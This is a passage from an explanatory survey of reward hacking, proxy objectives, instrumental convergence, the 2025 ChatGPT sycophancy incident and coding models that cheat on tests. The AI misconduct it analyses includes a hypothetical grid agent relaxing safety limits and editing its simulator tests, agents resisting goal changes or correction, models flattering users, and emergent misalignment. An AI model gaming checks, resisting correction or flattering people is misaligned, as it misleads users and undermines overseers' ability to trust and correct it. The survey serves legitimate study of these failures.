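Wang and Huang (2026) address this in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* with a related model, adapted from work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom on employees with several tasks. An agent divides limited effort among N qualities, but its evaluation covers only K of them. The agent puts too little effort into the others, though it does not necessarily abandon them, because Wang and Huang assume that training has also given it some of its designers' preferences. When effort on a measured quality also improves an unmeasured one, the agent neglects the unmeasured one less, but still neglects it unless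 the two always move together.

The same paper has an argument about open environments. If an agent has T tools, there is at least one quality to check for each tool, and another for each pair of tools that interact. When every pair interacts, the total is

T + T(T − 1)/2

or 15 for five tools and 210 for twenty. Suppose that testers write three checks for each tool. They cover everything with five tools, but only 60 of the 210 qualities, or 29%, with twenty. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking becomes more severe without limit as developers add tools. The counting doesn't establish that much. Many of the 150 unchecked combinations may hardly matter, and in a large set of tools most pairs may never meet.

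Real agents also don't optimize forever. Training runs end, money runs out, and a weak agent may never get past the third row of the recommender's table. Theorem 2 describes the long run but does not specify how long that is. Still, the assumption of endless optimization is the one most likely to become more accurate as agents improve. In five of the nine cases that Pan and colleagues tested, larger networks did worse on the true reward. People also have a reason to continue optimizing, because the measure they watch is still rising when the harm begins. One alternative to full optimization is a *quantilizer*, an agent that picks at random from, say, the best 10% of its options instead of always taking the best one. It gives up some performance to avoid the extremes.

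Companies also revise objectives often, and they would soon replace a recommender's proxy if it visibly drove users away. But revision takes time, and the 2010 selling program finished its whole order in about 20 minutes. Even slow harm is hard to catch when it affects something nobody measures, or people who cannot complain to the designers.

Adding the missing features to the proxy would not be enough by itself. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that include every feature people value but trade them off at the wrong rates. Suppose the recommender's designers add C and D to the proxy but weight A and B ten times as heavily as C and D. The agent then ends at about (7.04, 7.04, 0.70, 0.70), with a utility of 15.5, which is only slightly better than leaving C and D out.

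Cross and colleagues prove that if the possible states are bounded, then for any outcome in which no feature can improve without another getting worse, some proxy of this kind leads to that outcome. In their example, a restaurant agent is trained to value both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction. Its proxy rises with both, but the best plan under that proxy can be to serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction. The proof shows that such proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues stress that it does not show how likely training is to produce one.

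## How much a very capable agent would have to be told

Designers usually fix an incomplete objective by adding the missing term after they notice the harm. According to an older argument, they may not be able to do this with a very capable agent, because almost any open-ended goal gives such an agent reasons to gather resources and to stop people from interfering. There is also a more recent attempt to calculate how much a designer would have to tell the agent in advance for its objective to be safe.

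### Paperclips

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) imagines a superintelligence (an intellect that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field) whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Its well-meaning programmers gave it this goal by mistake. It turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. It also resists attempts to change its goal, because with a different goal it would make fewer paperclips.

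Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued more generally that advanced systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves, keep others from modifying their goals, and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and expected them to appear "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, thought the word misleading because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would get in the way of their other aims, and an agent could seek resources for a similar reason. Agents with very different final goals will therefore often have the same intermediate ones, which Bostrom called *instrumental convergence*. His companion claim, the *orthogonality thesis*, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If so, we can't count on an agent to abandon a badly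 chosen goal, such as making paperclips, as it becomes more intelligent.

The conclusion that such an agent is dangerous depends on four premises:

1. The agent chooses actions by working out what they will do for its goal, including well into the future.
2. More resources would always help with the goal, at least slightly.
3. The agent is capable enough to get the resources and to defeat attempts to stop it.
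4. Doing so costs the agent less, by the measure of its own goal, than it gains.

Bostrom describes cases where the fourth premise fails. An agent may find expansion not worth the effort if it has no easy way to get and use resources, or if it has rivals of similar power. The first premise is also a stronger assumption than it looks. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom argues that a superintelligence with one clearly identified top goal would keep that goal. He notes that people often have no such goal, so the reasoning need not apply to them.

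Asking for a fixed number of paperclips is not enough to avoid the second premise. Bostrom considers an agent that has to make exactly 32 and has made them. It can still use extra resources to check repeatedly that it counted correctly. Suppose the agent is 99% sure and each check halves its remaining doubt. The first check raises its chance of success by 0.5 percentage points, the second by 0.25 and the third by 0.125. If the agent sees no downside to checking, it never has a reason to stop. If it counts each check as a loss equal to 0.1 percentage points, it stops after three. A modest goal therefore protects people only if the agent also takes into account the downsides of pursuing it.

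None of this matters much in a closed environment. A chess program would win more games if it had a bigger computer and nobody could unplug it, but no legal chess move can achieve either. The 2010 selling program had access to a real market but could only sell. The argument applies to agents that can reach resources and off switches. The best evidence so far of how such agents behave comes from the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, discussed later.

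### Objectives that score only outcomes

Omohundro and Bostrom give reasons to expect trouble from a wrong goal, but they do not measure how hard it is to write a correct one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to measure this in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study what they call *consequentialist* objectives, which score the outcome and ignore how the agent produced it. The alternative is to score the actions themselves, as developers do when they train a model to imitate people. Scoring outcomes lets a designer reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but the agent may find a method the designer would never have allowed.

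In this model, the designer has a true reward, which scores every possible outcome between −1 and 1. This reward is too complicated to write down, so the designer gives the agent a proxy, and has to write it before anyone knows which environment the agent will face. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparison with two hypothetical agents. The first picks its actions with no information about the world or about what the designer wants. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but leaves the world about as good as it was. The *contemporary value* is the highest expected true reward that such an agent can get.

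The other agent understands the world perfectly but has an objective unrelated to anything the designer wants. For example, it might maximize the score that an untrained network gives to camera images. A superintelligent robot with that objective would rearrange everything it could reach to produce the highest-scoring images, and the world might become unrecognizable. The *primordial value* is the best expected true reward from an objective of this kind. Marklund and colleagues expect it to be close to zero, far below the contemporary value. A catastrophe is any performance below a threshold between these two values.

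This definition of "catastrophic" is looser than the word's ordinary meaning. It allows a threshold as high as the contemporary value, in which case an agent that left the world very slightly worse off than the fallen robot did would count as catastrophic. The word fits only if the threshold is well below the contemporary value.

### Counting the bits

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Theorem 1 gives a minimum for the number of bits about the true reward that the proxy must contain if the agent's expected true reward is to reach the threshold:

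bits ≥ D / a

where

D = v log₂(v / q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v) / (1 − q))

Here v is the threshold. The baseline term q is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward under such an unrelated objective. Marklund and colleagues call D the KL factor, after a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. D grows with the amount of information needed to pick out a safe outcome.

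The other quantity in the formula, a, is the highest *attainability* of any outcome. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a fully informed agent would succeed if it did its best to bring about exactly that outcome, averaged over all the environments it might face.

As an invented example, let the threshold be 0.5 and the baseline term 0.01. Then

D = 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.99) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 ≈ 2.3 bits

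The table shows what happens as attainability falls, and repeats the calculation for a much lower baseline term.

| Highest attainability | Minimum bits, baseline term 0.01 | Minimum bits, baseline term 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 9 |
| 1 in 10 | 23 | 90 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 | 9,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.3 million | 9 million |

Lowering attainability by a factor of 10,000 multiplies the requirement by 10,000, while lowering the baseline term by the same factor multiplies it by only about four.

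Marklund and colleagues explain the reason with a simplified case, which we can picture as ten sealed boxes of outcomes. In every box, one outcome in a hundred is good and the rest are bad. Chance decides which box opens, and the agent takes the outcome in it that the proxy scores highest. If the designer knew which box would open, guaranteeing a good outcome would take about 6.6 bits of information, because log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6, and getting a good outcome half the time would take at least 2.3 bits. Because the designer doesn't know, the proxy has to achieve that 50% success rate on average across all ten boxes, which takes at least 23 bits. Only one box opens, so the information about the other nine is wasted.

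A closed environment has few boxes. If a racing game starts the same way every time, a good agent can repeat the same finish every time, so attainability is close to 1 and the bound is only a couple of bits. In an open environment, an outcome includes what outsiders do. The building manager's heating agent might find one day that no glazier is free, another day that the tenants downstairs have gone home, and another that the electric heaters are sold out. An outcome that is available on one day may be impossible on another, and the manager's instruction has to cover all of them.

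The theorem gives only a minimum, so a proxy with more bits than this can still be unsafe. The minimum is also not always large. At an attainability of 1 in a million, it is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is less than many phone photos. A person's choice between two video clips supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million choices. At ten seconds each, that is about three years of full-time work for one person, which a large company could easily pay for. The several hundred judgements that taught a simulated robot to do a backflip would fall far short, but a backflip in a simulator is much easier to specify.

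### A coding agent on a power grid

Marklund and colleagues argue that the real requirement is far larger. They imagine a coding agent that develops and maintains the software for an electricity grid. If the agent does nothing, the company still has its grid and the people who run it, so it keeps the contemporary value. Random actions would do little damage either, because the agent needs considerable skill even to write a change that the company would accept.

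Now suppose the proxy is the number of outages, together with whether the software passes periodic tests in a simulator. Most outages on this grid are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent reduces outages by relaxing the limits. The new software might fail the simulator tests, so the agent changes the simulator too. Both scores look good, but the grid is now at serious risk of a very large blackout. Some of the coding models described earlier edited tests in much the same way, but nothing outside the exercise depended on those tests.

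The company could prevent this failure by keeping the limits and the simulator out of the agent's reach. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch a failure once they have identified it, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to list beforehand.

They estimate that specifying one outcome for this agent, including all its future requests, data and logs, might take terabytes. Any one outcome is very unlikely to be attainable, so the designer would need a contingency plan covering perhaps millions or billions of outcomes, which would take millions or billions of terabytes.

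The terabyte figure is hard to justify. The KL factor depends on how much information it takes to pick out *a* safe outcome, not on the length of a full description of one. If one outcome in a trillion were safe, 40 bits would be enough to pick one out. The requirement reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are vastly rarer than that. They could be, just as very few random strings of letters make a readable page, but Marklund and colleagues don't estimate how rare safe outcomes are on a real grid.

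### Between no optimization and too much

Theorem 1 is about an agent that optimizes its proxy perfectly. Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimizes a little can do better than either a perfect optimizer or an agent that knows nothing. They call this Goldilocks' Law.

The agent starts from all the policies that look equally good to someone with no information, and is equally likely to choose any of them. It then multiplies the probability of each policy by e^(λ × its expected proxy reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1. λ is the *optimization pressure*. When λ is zero, the proxy has no influence. As λ grows, the agent becomes almost certain to choose the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

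An invented example has 1,000 such policies. Of these, 600 do nothing useful, with a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 0.5. Another 399 are helpful, with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.9. The last one exploits a loophole, with a proxy reward of 3 and a true reward of 0.

| Optimization pressure λ | Average true reward | Chance of choosing the loophole |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.1% |
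| 1 | 0.75 | 1.2% |
| 1.5 | 0.77 | 3.6% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 48% |
| 5 | 0.02 | 98% |

Gentle optimization pressure mostly moves probability from the useless policies to the helpful ones, while strong pressure moves nearly all of it to the loophole. Even at the best setting, the agent is 36 times as likely to choose the loophole as it was with no optimization, which the average doesn't show. That increase might be acceptable for an agent that recommends films, but not for one that runs a power grid.

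Theorem 3 requires only that some of the starting policies are better than others. If so, however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some positive λ together beat the contemporary value. The theorem does not specify how to find either one or how large the gain will be. Developers already limit optimization in two similar ways, by stopping training early and by penalizing a language model for moving too far from its original version during reinforcement learning.

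An agent that stays close to uninformed behaviour does less. People want outcome-based objectives largely because a capable agent might find a cure for cancer that no researcher has thought of, and an agent restricted in this way is unlikely to find one. Marklund and colleagues therefore call for other methods, especially updating the proxy while the agent works. The designer can correct what the agent does, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of. In the box example, the designer can wait to see which box opens and then give information about only that box. This would remove most of the burden that Theorem 1 describes, provided that the designer responds before the agent acts and the agent accepts the correction. Bostrom's argument gives a reason to doubt that a very capable agent would accept it.

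### Outcomes that differ in ways nobody cares about

Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that knows one outcome is good can't infer anything about the rest. Real preferences are far from independent. For example, someone who dislikes a blackout on Monday will also dislike one on Tuesday.

The assumption can make the bound needlessly enormous. Suppose each outcome on the grid includes a record of 20 coin tosses that the agent cannot influence and nobody cares about. Then no outcome's attainability can exceed 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. With the figures used earlier, Theorem 1 requires over 2.4 million bits. But the coins don't make the designer's job any harder, because the meaning of "keep the lights on" doesn't depend on how they land.

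Marklund and colleagues recognise the limitation and prove a second theorem that allows a simple kind of generalization. They sort outcomes into groups, give every outcome in a group the same true reward, and keep the rewards of different groups independent. The bound has the same form, but a is now the agent's highest achievable chance of reaching a given group, rather than a given outcome. In the coin example, outcomes that differ only in the tosses belong to one group. If the agent can always reach some group, a is 1 and the requirement drops back to 2.3 bits.

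They argue that this relief is unlikely to be enough in practice. Their argument covers environments without chance and assumes, as an extreme case, that similar outcomes are equally attainable, so the agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none. A group is then no easier to reach than a single outcome, and the bound stays as high as before. The coin example doesn't fit this assumption even if the tosses are fixed in advance, because the agent can reach only the outcomes in the group that match those tosses. Much of what a log file records is irrelevant detail of this kind, so the assumption fails where generalization would help most.

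The second theorem also leaves out generalization between groups, which people do all the time. The short rule "Don't risk anyone's life" excludes a vast number of outcomes that otherwise have little in common. A short rule can still miss things, as the model of omitted features showed, and it helps only if the agent interprets it as its author would.

The bound is therefore convincing only for differences that matter to people. An open environment makes a safe objective harder to write if it contains many situations that need different answers and knowing the right answer in one doesn't help much in the others. Nobody has counted such situations for a power grid or anything else, so the theorem identifies what designers would need to know but doesn't show that it would be impractically much. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalization to future work.

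### Agents that are not maximizers

Marklund and colleagues also accept that their model does not directly describe current AI systems. Developers usually stop training before the agent has fully optimized its objective, then deploy a network whose parameters no longer change. Such a network is not explicitly maximizing anything when it runs, though some researchers worry that it might behave as if it were. Marklund and colleagues list the conditions under which frozen networks are safe as an open question, which the coin-game experiments do not settle.

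Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose gave a more optimistic view in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control". *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* quotes their estimate of a 1% risk that future AI will cause human extinction, which they call "a tail risk worth considering". They stress that developers have much more direct access to a neural network than anyone has to a human brain, because developers can inspect and adjust every number in the network. They also think human values are fairly easy for a model to learn. If so, training on ordinary human writing may already supply much of the information that Theorem 1 requires, and the designer would not need to provide it one judgement at a time.

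Their critics mostly doubt that evidence from present systems will apply to stronger ones. *Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control*, a short reply, makes this objection and adds that a model can learn what people value without adopting it as a goal. The second point matters for the bound because Theorem 1 counts information in the objective that the agent actually optimizes. A model may predict that people would hate a blackout, but this does not help if its objective counts only outages and test results. Pope and Belrose's 1% is a judgement, and neither side's argument gives a reliable figure for the risk.

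There is some experimental evidence on whether language models fail in the single-minded way that Bostrom's argument suggests. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models many times on the same task and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the average result is from the right one, and *variance* is how much the results scatter around their own average. Suppose an agent has to keep a room at 21 degrees. If four runs all end at 24, the squared error is 9, and all of it is bias. If they end at 18, 24, 18 and 24, the average squared error is again 9, but the average temperature is 21, so all of the error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. It is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. An agent that competently pursued one wrong goal would score close to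 0.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. Errors became less coherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could have explained the pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short runs on the same question. The long runs were clearly less coherent, although they were about as accurate.

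Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent than those of smaller ones on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making these networks larger reduced their bias faster than their variance. They seem to have learned where to go sooner than how to follow a long path there reliably.

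Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their results are evidence against the assumption that a more capable system automatically behaves more like a maximizer. But error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. The larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and that share can rise even when variance falls sharply. All the models date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

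A more serious limit is that the tasks had correct objectives, or at least Hägele and colleagues saw no meaningful difference between the answers marked as right and the answers people wanted. They point out that a model can be biased because it departs from its training objective or because that objective departs from what its designers intended. Better training can reduce the first kind of bias, along with the variance, but not the second. If the objective is wrong, they worry that the second kind would come to dominate as models improve. Marklund and colleagues study this situation, so the two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

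They differ more over random behaviour. In Marklund and colleagues' model it is harmless, because an agent that acts at random never manages to change the grid's software. But an agent that is good enough to get its changes accepted, and erratic about which changes it makes, could cause a blackout without pursuing any goal that required one.

Erratic errors are easy to reduce when a task can be repeated without consequences. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to the same question, and the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. They note that this is impractical for an agent acting in the world, because it usually can't return to the starting point. For example, if the heating agent closes the wrong valve and the pipes burst, it can't undo the damage by trying again.

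## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, the language model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users. In Hägele and colleagues' terms, the fault was bias rather than variance, because averaging many replies would not have removed their lean towards agreement.

Researchers call excessive agreement, flattery or validation *sycophancy*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, says that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

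### How a thumbs-up becomes a goal

Nobody at OpenAI told the model to flatter people. Developers usually turn human feedback into a chatbot's goal in the same way as for the simulated robot that learned to do a backflip. People rate replies, for example with ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A reward model learns to predict those ratings, and the language model is then trained to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

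The rating is a proxy for how much the reply helped. A user may give a thumbs-up to a reply that calls their business plan brilliant, then lose their savings a year later, and the rating will stay the same. If praise tends to earn a thumbs-up, the reward model learns to score praise highly, and the language model learns to produce it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who judge them instead of improving their answers.

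OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's written rules for model behavior), and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It calls this an early assessment, and outsiders can't check it because they have no access to the training data.

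OpenAI's first explanation was simpler. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It also says OpenAI uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down to teach its models, but it doesn't make clear how much of this was new. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood the update to be the first to use thumbs data as an additional reward. Lowe thought including it at all was risky, because people don't understand all the ways it can go wrong.

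### A modest weight that reverses the order

OpenAI's two posts do not give the weights, but an invented example shows how small they could be. Someone asks ChatGPT whether to put their savings into a café. A candid reply points out that the plan leaves out the rent, and a flattering reply calls the plan inspired. The main signal scores the candid reply 0.80 and the flattering one 0.70. A thumbs signal scores them 0.50 and 0.90. A third signal measures how well a reply fits what ChatGPT remembers about the user, and gives the same scores as the thumbs signal. Each reply's total is the weighted average of its three scores.

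For the last column, we assume that both replies were equally likely before training and that training multiplies each one's probability by e^(50 × its total score). This is the rule from Marklund and colleagues' model, with an optimization pressure of 50.

| Weights | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Chance of the flattering reply after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0.7% |
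| 85% main, 15% thumbs | 0.755 | 0.730 | 22% |
| 85% main, 15% memory | 0.755 | 0.730 | 22% |
| 70% main, 15% thumbs, 15% memory | 0.710 | 0.760 | 92% |

The two replies tie when the new signals have a combined weight of 20%. Either signal alone leaves the candid reply ahead, so a team testing one change at a time might approve both. With just one signal added, flattery is already much more common, but most replies are still candid. Adding both puts the flattering reply ahead, although the main signal scores the replies exactly as before. OpenAI reported a similar pattern, in which each change had looked beneficial on its own.

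### Why the tests passed it

Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the update's mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, whereas flattery put ordinary users asking for advice at risk. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT‑4o for some time and was researching emotional reliance, but none of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy.

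The company also ran an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small group of users and compares their responses with those of people using the old one. These tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures. The test had the same weakness as the training, because a model that had learned to earn approval by flattery would also get good ratings. OpenAI's researchers would have missed the problem with the boat-racing agent in the same way if they had looked only at its score.

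Before launch, some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good test results and users who seemed to like the model. It launched the update, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch even when the A/B results are good, and to add tests for sycophancy.

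### One provider and 500 million users

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI. If flattery seriously harmed one user in 100,000 each week, for example by encouraging someone to stop taking a medicine they needed, that would be 5,000 people. This rate is invented for illustration, and the real rate is unknown.

A trial can miss such harm. At the same invented rate, a week-long test with 10,000 users has about a 10% chance of including even one case. The test would need about 300,000 users for a 95% chance of at least one, and somebody would still have to notice it and connect it to the model. The harm that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender did to its community's well-being would be at least as hard to see in a trial of that size.

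Scale also removes a protection people get from asking around. A friend who flatters everyone misleads only a few people, and their other friends may disagree. An update that makes ChatGPT flatter its users exposes all of them to the same tendency in the same week.

On the other hand, a single provider can withdraw a faulty model for everyone. OpenAI gives this timeline:

| Date in April 2025 | Event |
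|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | The rollout begins |
| Friday 25 | The rollout is complete |
| Sunday 27 | OpenAI decides that the behaviour is not acceptable, and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 | OpenAI starts returning everyone to an earlier version, which takes about 24 hours |

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Changing it was the fastest way to reduce the flattery because it needed no new training. Users' complaints also helped, since OpenAI was watching their feedback. In the 2010 crash, by contrast, other traders' reactions had made the error worse.

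This is strong evidence that wide reach doesn't have to cause lasting harm. But the flattery was unusually easy to notice. If it had increased a little with each update, users might not have complained, and OpenAI might have seen only rising approval. Replacing the model also could not undo a resignation letter or break-up message that somebody had already sent.

### What flattering replies do to people

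OpenAI withdrew the update before researchers could run a trial of it, but they have tested other flattering chatbots. The best-known experiments are by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and included only cases where the community had decided that the poster was. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. The GPT‑4o version they tested dated from November 2024, according to their 2025 preprint, so the flattery did not begin with the April update.

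They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

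After the live chats, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. Their willingness to apologise or repair the relationship was about half a point lower. The effects were larger in the two reading experiments. In an exploratory analysis of people's messages to the other person in the conflict, 50% of the flattered group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

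These experiments compare flattery with disapproval, so they can't show how much of the difference came from the flattery. Someone a chatbot has criticised for eight rounds may apologise more than they would have without any advice. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot. In their main study, 1,364 people used a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none, for three weeks. By the end, the flattered group rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, and the neutral group rated theirs at 5.70. The two groups spent about as much time with other people. In a separate study of 1,099 people, those who had one conversation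 with a flattering chatbot did not blame the other person in a conflict more than those who talked to a neutral one. This suggests that disapproval may account for part of the large effect in the earlier experiments.

A chatbot that flatters can also give useful information. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made choices in tasks such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Yet on average, people who used it moved away from their first leaning, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted the opposite. Making the chatbot more flattering weakened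 the effect but did not reverse it.

That result may not apply to a quarrel with a friend, where the chatbot gets only one side and has few facts to add. It may not hold for every factual task either. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to find a hidden number rule with a chatbot's help. An ordinary GPT chatbot made them less likely to find the rule and more confident in their guesses, much like a chatbot instructed to confirm their beliefs. People who saw random sequences that fitted the true rule did better, because some of the numbers contradicted their guesses.

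The studies mostly support the idea that flattery earns higher ratings. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that people enjoyed the extra-flattering chatbot less than the ordinary one, which was already fairly flattering. People seem to like flattery only up to a point, so training on thumbs-up data would not necessarily keep increasing it.

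### Allegations, signs of distress and proof

Some people believe that ChatGPT has caused much worse harm than a missed apology. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* reports that a court has grouped a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers plan to file more. These lawsuits contain allegations, and grouping them does not test whether the allegations are true.

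OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts the percentages into about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, based on 800 million weekly users.

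These figures count signs in conversations. They don't show how many of these people became ill or suicidal because of ChatGPT, since many would have been in distress anyway and some may have turned to the chatbot for help. They also date from about six months after the flattering update, when ChatGPT's default model was GPT‑5.

Detection errors matter a lot when a problem is this rare. Suppose only 0.01% of users actually have the symptoms, and a detector finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.07% of users, and roughly seven in eight of those would be false alarms. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives and its estimates may change significantly.

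The experiments assigned people to chatbots at random, so the results show that flattering replies can themselves change people's judgements and intentions, usually modestly and over a short period. They don't show that the April update caused any particular psychosis or suicide, but they can't rule it out either, because a few thousand ordinary volunteers would be unlikely to include anyone with such a rare reaction.

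### Flattery in 2026 models

Recent tests mostly measure whether a model gives in when a user disagrees with it. Giving in was only part of what went wrong with ChatGPT in April 2025, when it also praised people who had not argued with it.

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a second language model play a user who is wrong and won't accept it. The simulated user kept arguing for up to 25 turns and adapted each message to the last reply. The test used 100 questions based on a false fact and 100 based on a stereotype. A model counted as giving in if it stated the false claim as true in its own voice.

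| Model | False facts: gave in within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotypes: gave in within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The false-fact figures include the 2% to 8% of questions where the model did not give the correct answer even at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies, including its own, though a human checker agreed with 88% of a sample of its verdicts. Few users would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, so the five-turn figures are probably closer to everyday use. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's working notes, the notes often still contained the correct answer when the model gave in, so in those cases it did not give in for lack of knowledge.

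How often a model changes its answer can depend on the kind of pressure a user applies. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, had 11 models judge 240 short moral stories, then either stated the opposite opinion or just questioned the answer. A fairly confident opposite opinion raised GPT‑5 mini's rate of changing its verdict by 38 percentage points, but a mild challenge raised it by only 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the challenge raised the rate more (22 points) than the opinion did (13). Model rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated, so a single sycophancy score for each model can be misleading.

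There is no clear sign that models are steadily becoming less sycophantic. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives three generations of Google's Gemini models average sycophancy scores of 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48, so the newest scores about the same as the oldest. Flattery does not seem to be getting steadily worse either. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more flattery over time.

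## Coding models that learned to cheat and changed more widely

The faulty signal in ChatGPT's training rewarded approval, and the model got better at winning it. A faulty reward can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection to that reward. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* that language models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also behaved worse in situations unrelated to passing tests. If the finding is general, a loophole in one coding task's *scorer*, the program or model that decides whether the agent's work counts as a success, can alter what a model aims at everywhere people use it.

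### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Betley and colleagues had found a similar effect earlier in 2025 without using any reward. In *Emergent misalignment*, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT‑4o, training the finished model a little further on a small set of examples. The set contained 6,000 requests for Python code, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). Each answer had a security hole that the user had not asked for and was not warned about.

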